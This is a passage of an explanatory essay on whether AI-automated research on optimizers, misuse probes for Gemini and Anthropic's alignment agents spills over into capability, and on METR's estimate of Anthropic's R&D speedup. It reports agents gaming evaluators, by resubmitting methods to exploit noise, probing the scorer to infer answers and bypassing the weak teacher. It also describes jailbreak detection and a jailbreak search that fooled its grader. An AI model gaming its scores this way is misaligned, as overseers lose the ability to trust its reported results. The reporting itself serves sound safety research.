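A readable rule can suggest improvements before anyone has a theory of it. Apart from decay, Lion moves every weight up or down by the same amount, so a machine can send its step to another using one bit per weight. *Lion Cub* (2024) uses this to speed up training across several machines, though the one-bit format sometimes causes loss spikes. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) considers a scheme in which each machine sends only signs and the majority sign sets the direction for each weight. This can go wrong because the majority sign can differ from the sign of the average, as it does when three machines compute 10, −1 and −1. Neither idea depends on knowing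 that Lion limits the size of the weights.

### From induction heads to new architectures

Human interpretability research is the best place to look for a case that began with understanding. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, a company that pursues this research largely for safety, published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up later, the head makes "Potter" more likely. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads may account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

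People designing alternatives to the transformer turned this idea into a test. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) presents H3, which builds on state-space models. These models keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, so they need less computation for long texts, but they were worse than transformers at language. The designers used two artificial tasks to find out what the models lacked. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In associative recall, it has to learn pairs of keys and tokens from its input and then supply the token that goes with a given key. These tests needed only two-layer models and 5,000 training examples.

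Earlier state-space models did badly on both tasks, so H3's designers added components for remembering and comparing tokens. On a standard collection of web text, H3 came within 0.4 perplexity points of a transformer. A 125-million-parameter version that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 points. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli et al., 2023) used similar tests to design Hyena and reported that, on texts of about 2,000 tokens, it matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute.

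The interpretability research had given these designers a good proxy task. A recall test can show within minutes what ability a tiny model lacks, which is hard to tell from the model's loss on ordinary text. *Zoology* (2023) calls the general approach "mechanistic design", in which researchers use explanations of how networks work to design architectures and learning algorithms.

*Zoology* also gives a reason not to credit interpretability with the whole gain. Work on associative recall in neural networks goes back to 1969, and researchers tested several recurrent networks on it between 2014 and 2017. H3's designers might have chosen a similar test without Anthropic's paper, though they would have had less reason to think it mattered for language models.

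Hyena and H3 did not replace the transformer, but the later Mamba architecture builds on H3, and its designers also tested it on an induction head task. Companies including AI21 Labs and NVIDIA have trained large hybrid models that contain Mamba layers. These links make induction heads the best candidate for strict spillover from research aimed at understanding. How much the explanation of induction heads contributed is unknown, because nobody can rerun the history without it.

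### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has had a far larger effect on products. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which behavior they preferred. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. Part of the motivation was alignment, since people can often recognize the behavior they want even when they can't write a formula for it.

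OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI then used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

RLHF meets most of the conditions for strict spillover, but its purpose was mixed, because a system that does what people want is also a better product. The type of gain is also debatable. The small model was better than GPT-3 at giving people what they had asked for, but it didn't know more, so it was more capable only in the sense of being more useful. The gain came from a training method that didn't require explaining what goes on inside a model, so RLHF is evidence about safety research more than about research into understanding.

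Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable to them, and that researchers needed a simple method in place before they could study harder alignment problems. Critics reply that ChatGPT's success brought so much money and attention into AI that even a short delay might have mattered. They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the work, which no experiment can settle.

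### Whether to publish interpretability findings

Cases like H3 have led some safety researchers to ask whether they should publish what they learn about how models work internally. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports the research but encourages people to keep it private if it could significantly advance capabilities. On this view, the small effect so far is not very reassuring, because explanations good enough to make AI safe would probably also be good enough to improve its capabilities.

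There are several reasons to publish anyway. Other researchers can find mistakes in a published explanation and build on it, and newcomers can learn the field. Developers have made much of their progress through scale and trial and error, so they may gain less from an explanation than safety researchers do. Secrecy could also confine the best knowledge of how models work to the few companies that train the largest ones. People who favor caution can answer that a single finding may be enough to do harm and can't be withdrawn once it is public.

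Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. Researchers would first share findings with high potential to advance capabilities with a small, trusted group, and publish the rest widely. This is sensible, but it requires someone to recognize that potential in advance. The paper on induction heads would probably have passed such a review, since it described existing transformers and proposed no new architecture.

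Research agents could make publication riskier by making it easier to try out ideas from papers. TrainExplorer and Karpathy's agent both benefited from published methods. But turning an explanation into a method is harder, and there is less evidence that agents can do it.

### Explanations from AI systems

None of the AI systems described so far is documented to have produced an explanation of training, for the sake of understanding or safety, that later raised capability. There may be such a case among less prominent projects or in unpublished work inside companies.

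None of the closest cases clearly shows improvement bringing understanding, or understanding bringing improvement. A machine found Lion's update rule, but people explained why it works. OPTScientist's hypotheses and OPAL's reasons for its edits are explanations of a sort. However, both teams judged their agents mainly by how well the models trained, so an optimizer could win even if its explanation was wrong. The agent that found an unrequested pruning technique for Zimmer and colleagues was trying to lower perplexity throughout.

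## What happens when the same tools are aimed at safety goals

AlphaEvolve, the program search that sped up Gemini's training, can optimize anything that software can score. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported using it to design classifiers that detect attempts to misuse Gemini. Later that year, Anthropic gave agents the task of making models less deceptive and less prone to flattery. These agents were much like those that rewrite training recipes. Both projects had safety goals from the start, so they show how well the tools work for safety and whether this work also makes models more capable.

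### Probes that read Gemini's activations

A company can check every request to its model with a second language model, but this can double the cost if the second model is equally capable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the request is harmful. The model already computes the activations, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

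The team trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look a lot like ordinary questions from programmers and security staff. The simplest design scores every token and takes the average:

probe score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations of the *n* tokens, and *w* is a list of learned weights. The probe flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

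Averaging works badly on long prompts. Suppose 50 tokens asking for an attack score 8 each, in the middle of 99,950 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average is −0.9955, almost the same as the harmless code alone. In the team's tests, averaging missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%. Training on long prompts fixed most of this but cost 22 times as much, so the team wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

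### What AlphaEvolve found

The team gave AlphaEvolve an attention probe as its starting program and scored candidates by a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks. After about 2,500 designs, the search had closed roughly half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible probe.

The team had also worked on the problem by hand. Their MultiMax design scores every token in several ways and adds up the highest score from each. In the example above, the highest score is 8 however much harmless code surrounds the request. Another hand-made design averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. AlphaEvolve independently arrived at something close to MultiMax, and by the end of the search it had added complicated gates and regularization.

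| Classifier | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 4.8% | 11.3% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Hand-made window probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

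AlphaEvolve's probe clearly beat the older designs but was no better than the best hand-made ones. When the team resampled its training runs to see how often each design would win, the hand-made window probe beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time. The search therefore did about as well as specialists working on the same problem.

The table also shows that AlphaEvolve's probe did worse than its starting point on two measures that the search didn't score. These were jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's defenses, and false alarms on long ordinary prompts. A probe that reacts more to long prompts will probably raise more false alarms, but the window probe's result shows that the loss on jailbreaks was avoidable.

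Kramár and colleagues also had trouble with the evaluator. Probes trained from different random seeds vary in quality, so some of the early progress was luck. The team began scoring each candidate on several seeds. In a separate search, AlphaEvolve looked for prompts that would produce new jailbreaks for testing. Some of its jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a successful attack. The team recommends starting with a short search, checking measures that the search doesn't optimize, repairing the evaluator and only then running a longer search. This takes a lot of human work, which the figure of 2,500 automatic designs doesn't reflect.

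Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and the team says its findings informed that work. It is unclear how much AlphaEvolve contributed to those probes, because the team selected the hand-made window probe for further study. A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. When the window probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. None of these methods does much against attackers who adapt to the defense.

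The search produced no capability spillover in Gemini itself. A probe reads the model's activations without changing its weights, so it can't make the model better at anything. It could, however, affect who can use a powerful model by making it cheaper to offer safely to the public.

### Agents that repair alignment failures

Anthropic's agents do change the weights, so their work could affect capability directly. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems to work on, one at a time:

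- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the result on a shared forum. The agents had to write a short paper about each method before seeing its score, so they couldn't invent a reason afterwards. Methods could not use benchmark data, answers from a stronger model, or answers written by the agents. Another copy of Claude checked the code for violations.

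The score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

closed share = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so an agent couldn't succeed by specializing in one. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or 43%. If it closes 90% on two and nothing on the third, it scores zero.

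The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced the bad behavior in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated multi-turn conversations. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize.

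The agents mostly used known techniques, as did the agents that improved training recipes. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. To get cleaner examples, they shifted the model's activations away from flattery while it was writing. For power seeking, 95% of the methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, which interpretability research had identified.

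Cheating was less common than the benchmark results for other agents might suggest. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case noise gave it a better score. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low count is weak evidence about agents that do.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

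The study also collected ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, which the team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human participants received $150 an hour.

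This comparison favors the agents in several ways. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the method is. The geometric mean heavily penalized untested ideas because failing any one benchmark reduced the score to zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the general capability check and scored above zero.

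In its summary, Anthropic highlights the result on deception, where agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 60 to 70%. Anthropic sees the study as support for a division of labor in which agents find promising methods and people refine them, and doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison.

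In another test, the team gave agents in 30 new runs a human idea as a starting point and let agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need a person to choose the method, at least when people had already chosen the problem and built the tests.

### From small models to Claude

Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, had to improve it and could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus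 4.8.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet optimized for the same audit that produced the final score, and the early version had already had some training on alignment data. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the production procedure has to cover many behaviors besides the ten in the audit.

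Anthropic lists other limits. The team didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. It checked general capability only with tests of college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, so the methods may have damaged other skills. The report Anthropic first posted on its blog said that the methods improved safety "while preserving capability", but the later version says only "largely preserving".

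An earlier test on a production model was less successful. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's judgments serve as training data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will someday have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

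PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The task was to judge which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. Their best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

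When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. According to the summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, because they tried only one simple way of prompting it to choose between replies. The failed test therefore doesn't show that the other methods would fail too, but it is the study's only evidence at production scale.

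The agents also found ways to cheat that nobody on the team had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so an agent could work out the correct answer to a question by changing only that prediction and checking whether the score rose. Some agents working on code ignored the weak teacher and ran the programs to see which ones worked. The team disqualified these entries.

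Weak-to-strong supervision also shows how a safety goal can be measured by a capability score. The research was meant to help people supervise stronger models, but PGR measures how accurately the student performs a task. A method that raises PGR on real problems would help any company train a model where good labels are scarce, even if the company doesn't care about supervision. If the gain had held on Sonnet 4, it would have been close to spillover in the strict sense, although the score rewarded task performance from the beginning.

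### DiscoPOP, a loss that serves both purposes

An older case is harder to assign to either side. In June 2024, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to invent new losses for preference training. This kind of training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. For each pair, the software computes

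*ρ* = log[*p*(preferred) / *p*₀(preferred)] − log[*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected)]

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training. If *ρ* is positive, the model has moved towards the preferred answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method people designed in 2023, uses the loss

*L* = log(1 + e^(−*βρ*))

where *β* is a constant. GPT-4 saw the code for several such losses with their results, and proposed a new one. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, reported the score back to GPT-4 and repeated this for about 100 losses. One of them, which the team named DiscoPOP, is

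*L* = (1 − *s*) × log(1 + e^(−*βρ*)) + *s* × e^(−*βρ*)

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βρ*/*τ*))

The constant *τ* sets how sharply the loss switches between its two parts. The loss is mostly DPO's when *ρ* is well below zero, where *s* is close to 0, and mostly the exponential part when *ρ* is well above zero. At *ρ* = 0 the two parts count equally, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.85. The curve isn't convex, unlike most losses people design for this purpose.

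The gain was modest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that the search hadn't used, the DiscoPOP model's answers beat those of a GPT-4 reference model 13.2% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 11.2% for DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. When the scores were corrected for answer length, a publicly released DPO model scored 14.7% and the DiscoPOP model 14.8%. The loss that had scored highest in the search did worse than DPO on the new test, another example of a search adapting too closely to its evaluator. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) tries to make transfer part of the method by searching for a loss on simulated physical control tasks and then using it for language models.

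Lu and colleagues present preference training as a way to align models with human values and prevent harmful answers. But they scored candidate losses with MT-Bench, which measures the quality of a model's answers in conversation, so their search was aimed at capability. The same loss can train honesty or programming skill, depending on whether the preferred answers in the training pairs are more honest or are better solutions to programming problems. Anthropic's agents similarly applied DPO to power seeking. As with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a better method of this kind helps anyone who wants to change a model's behavior.

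### The argument from cheap scores

These projects suggest that the same tools could advance capability faster than safety even without spillover, that is, even if no safety finding ever makes a model more capable. A search has to test many candidates, so it can only improve what a test measures. If capability has more tests that are reliable and easy to run than safety does, the tools will improve capability faster.

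In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) study the performance of computer systems such as networks and databases, and explain what makes a problem suitable for these tools. Engineers can run a candidate program on typical workloads and measure whether it is faster. They can usually check easily that it still does its job, for instance that a load balancer has assigned every task. The code to be changed is often short enough for a person to understand, and a simulator makes each test cheap. In most of their case studies, a search matched or beat the best human design within hours, for at most a few tens of dollars. One search found an algorithm that balances a language model's work between GPUs five times faster than the best known method.

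Most AI safety problems lack some of these properties. Developers can time a kernel to see whether it is faster, but a flawed argument that a model is safe can look as convincing as a sound one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if no AI system sabotages the research, agents could make systematic, undetected mistakes on tasks that people find hard to judge, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't aligned.

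Karpathy's remark that agents do worse on anything "softer", which The Decoder reported, is consistent with this. In the full interview, on the podcast No Priors, he calls faster kernels a perfect fit for automatic research and says that "if you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it". He also says models are weaker at things like understanding what a person intended or knowing when to ask, because companies improve them with reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answer. If he is right, soft research problems are harder to automate both because the search has no good score to follow and because the agent has had less useful training for them.

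According to Anthropic's April study, alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research. The August study contains a similar prediction, that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. Both are the judgments of experienced researchers, and nobody has measured the difference.

### How well the argument fits the cases

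The results support the first half of the argument, that search works where a good score exists. Misuse detection has labeled examples, and the ten alignment problems have public benchmarks. But the researchers chose these problems for that reason. Anthropic says it picked weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success. So the successes can't show how agents would do on safety problems that lack such a measure.

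The second half of the argument, that capability has more such scores, needs some qualification. Safety has more usable scores than this might imply, enough for agents to work on ten problems at once. Some capabilities are also hard to score. Testing whether an agent does well in a project lasting weeks takes weeks, and improvements that appear only in large training runs are expensive to find.

The clearer difference is where the scores come from. Developers already record running time and training loss when they train a model. For the Gemini probes, by contrast, cybersecurity experts had to collect and label attacks and harmless requests that resemble them. Anthropic's team had to find several benchmarks for every failure and validate each one. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. This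 version of the argument is more hopeful because people can build new evaluations, and each one opens another problem to automatic search.

Some misleading scores are also easier to detect than others. The Lion team could test its optimizer on a larger model to see whether the gain held. Safety scores can be harder to check, because some dangerous behaviors appear only after a model has worked independently for a long time, or in situations no tester thought of. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviors involved. A search that optimized for the old audits would not have been rewarded for removing those behaviors.

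### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The argument also depends on safety scores measuring something other than capability. But in *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that many safety scores rose with general capability and training compute. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. *Safetywashing* recommends that safety research focus on goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability.

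Some safety scores also rise when a model becomes more capable, which makes them worse targets for automatic search than they appear. An agent told to raise such a score might do it by making the model more capable, since the score doesn't separate those gains from gains in safety. The choice of benchmark would then have caused capability spillover, and the team might report it as a safety result.

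This probably doesn't explain much of the August results. The correlation in *Safetywashing* comes from comparing different models, while Anthropic's agents compared each model with itself before and after half an hour of training. Most of their methods used the model's own answers, which are a poor source of new knowledge. Hallucination is perhaps the most likely exception, because a model that reads a source more accurately will make fewer unsupported claims about it.

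The study's capability check can't settle the question because it only screens for losses. It rejects a method if the trained model does clearly worse than the original on any of the three capability tests, but a method that made the model better at mathematics would pass. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022 that researchers report changes in both directions. Doing so here would require no extra experiments, since the evaluator already runs all three tests on every model the agents submit. Reporting these results for the 1,601 attempts across ten problems would also provide the first large sample of how often an automated search for safety methods makes a model more capable.

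## Who uses the discoveries and how much they add up to

Google was already using both Lion and the Gemini tiling heuristic when it announced them, but there is little public information about who has adopted the published discoveries since. The effects of these discoveries are small next to recent estimates of how much AI speeds up a whole company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI probably accounts for most of the change.

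### Who has used Lion

Google used about 3,000 TPU days to find Lion. Chen and colleagues published the code on GitHub, so anyone can copy it in a few lines, though they have to find a new learning rate and weight decay.

The only production use the team names for Lion is training the model that predicts clicks on Google's search advertisements. Outside Google, the startup MosaicML used Lion to train MPT-7B, an open language model from 2023, according to the model's documentation. Few other uses are documented. Developers don't have to announce which optimizer they use, and many companies no longer publish their training recipes, so Lion could have more users than the public record shows. But its results on language models give little reason to expect many users among the leading developers.

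### From a private rule to a product

Google described the tiling heuristic in a white paper but did not publish the heuristic itself. Other developers probably lose little by this, because the rule suits one kernel on Google's chips. The tool that found it is more useful to them because they can use it on their own code.

AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, 14 months after Google announced it. Customers run the evaluator on their own computers and send the scores back to Google's service.

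Klarna, a Swedish payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improved the model's quality, as Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, the search explored roughly 6,000 programs in three weeks. If it ran around the clock, that is about 12 an hour, the same rate as autoresearch on one GPU. Klarna also kept "bit-exact reproducibility", which presumably means that repeating a run gives an identical model. It can't mean that the new code produces the same model as the old code, because the quality changed.

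Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, reports a speedup of about 4 times in both training and using models that predict the forces between atoms. This is far larger than the 1% that Google saved on Gemini, probably because fewer engineers had already worked on Schrödinger's code. But it matters less for the most capable AI systems, since Schrödinger doesn't train one.

InfoQ points out that all the figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. It also quotes a practitioner who thinks results like these depend heavily on well-designed test environments, which get less attention than the language models. A customer who can't write a good evaluator will get little from the service.

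Google has moved AlphaEvolve from pilot tests to regular use in designing its next TPUs. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months.

### How the routes compare

Karpathy released autoresearch openly, along with nanochat, the project he tested it on. Anyone who trains nanochat can use the improved recipe, and anyone with a suitable GPU can start a new search. AlphaLab soon used a similar loop as a baseline for its own system.

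| Route | Example | Who can benefit | How soon | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the result | Lion | Anyone | On publication, after Google | Retune a few settings |
| Internal use | Gemini tiling heuristic | Google | Once the tests are finished | Nothing more |
| Selling the tool | AlphaEvolve | Google Cloud customers | 14 months after the announcement | Build an evaluator and pay for a search |
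| Releasing the tool | autoresearch | Anyone with a suitable GPU | On release | Run a search, with a new evaluator for other tasks |

Publication spreads a discovery fastest, but the owner decides whether to publish. Selling a discovery tool earns the seller income and lets each customer keep its own discoveries private. For a company that competes on model quality, internal use is the obvious choice for any discovery that gives it a real advantage.

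In response to METR's assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His second reason is a concern about capability spillover in the loose sense. If other companies think the same way, outsiders will mostly learn about the less valuable discoveries.

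### What a 1% saving buys

If a training run costs $100 million, a faster kernel that cuts the cost by 1% saves the developer $1 million, which it can use in several ways.

A developer that would have spent $100 million to train a model can train the same model for $99 million. It saves the full $1 million if it rents its chips by the hour. If it owns them, it saves some electricity and can use the chips for other work slightly sooner.

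It can instead spend the full $100 million and get 1/0.99, or 1.01 times, as much training. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would then have about 0.5% more parameters and train on about 0.5% more data. In the scaling study that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss fell roughly in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05. By that formula, a loss of 2 would fall by

2 × (1 − 1.01^(−0.05)) = 0.001

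This improvement is too small for anyone using the model to notice, and is a third of what Wen and colleagues required before they kept a change to a setting.

A lab that saves 1% on a $100 million training run can also spend the $1 million on more experiments. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 500,000 GPU-hours. Semenov and colleagues used about 30,000 to train the 2,900 models in their comparison of optimizers, so the saving would pay for 16 studies of that size. If those studies together found one more saving of 1%, they would pay for themselves on the next $100 million run. Experiments are therefore the use of saved compute most likely to lead to further gains.

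The experiments could also be about safety. The five-day project that Anthropic's agents ran on weak-to-strong supervision cost about $18,000, so $1 million would pay for 55 such projects. Whether the experiments are about safety depends on the developer's priorities, and a faster kernel doesn't make it more or less likely.

### How one developer divides its compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides some evidence on those priorities. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research done by AI, the share was about 12%, as Reuters reported in Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

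If Anthropic divided the $1 million in the same proportion, safety would get $60,000. But an average doesn't show what a company does with extra compute, and one week may not be typical. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic itself also points out that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much compute. The 6% therefore probably understates the effort that goes into safety.

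Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This makes the safety figure conservative, but it also groups ordinary capability research with the mixed projects from which spillover is most likely. A separate figure for the mixed projects would be more useful for assessing spillover than the overall split.

### The share of research that AI leads

The same post introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

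Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages from July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

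Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in this figure. An AI system rates the work of AI systems, and there is no standard method, so another company's 26% might mean something different.

A larger problem is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. As with the Gemini kernel, speeding up one part of the work saves only the time that part took. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower if people spend much of the time they save checking Claude's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

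The amount of code is a poor guide for the same reason. Anthropic's staff were producing about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. If writing code used to take half of their time and became eight times as fast, their work as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/8)). Kwa's post tries to convert the code figure into a research speedup. A more pessimistic comment in a discussion of the post is that faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but the team may find good ones only about as often as before.

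### How much faster models improve

METR looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, not at task counts. From August to October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and interviewed staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

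The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The answer depends on which models the comparison includes.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
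| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The figures for the two system cards come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Opus card, from September, does not go as far as claiming a doubling. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Overall, METR judges that there has been a doubling, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

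Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The two versions are consistent, but the public one would have given readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

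METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, the pace without the additional help from AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

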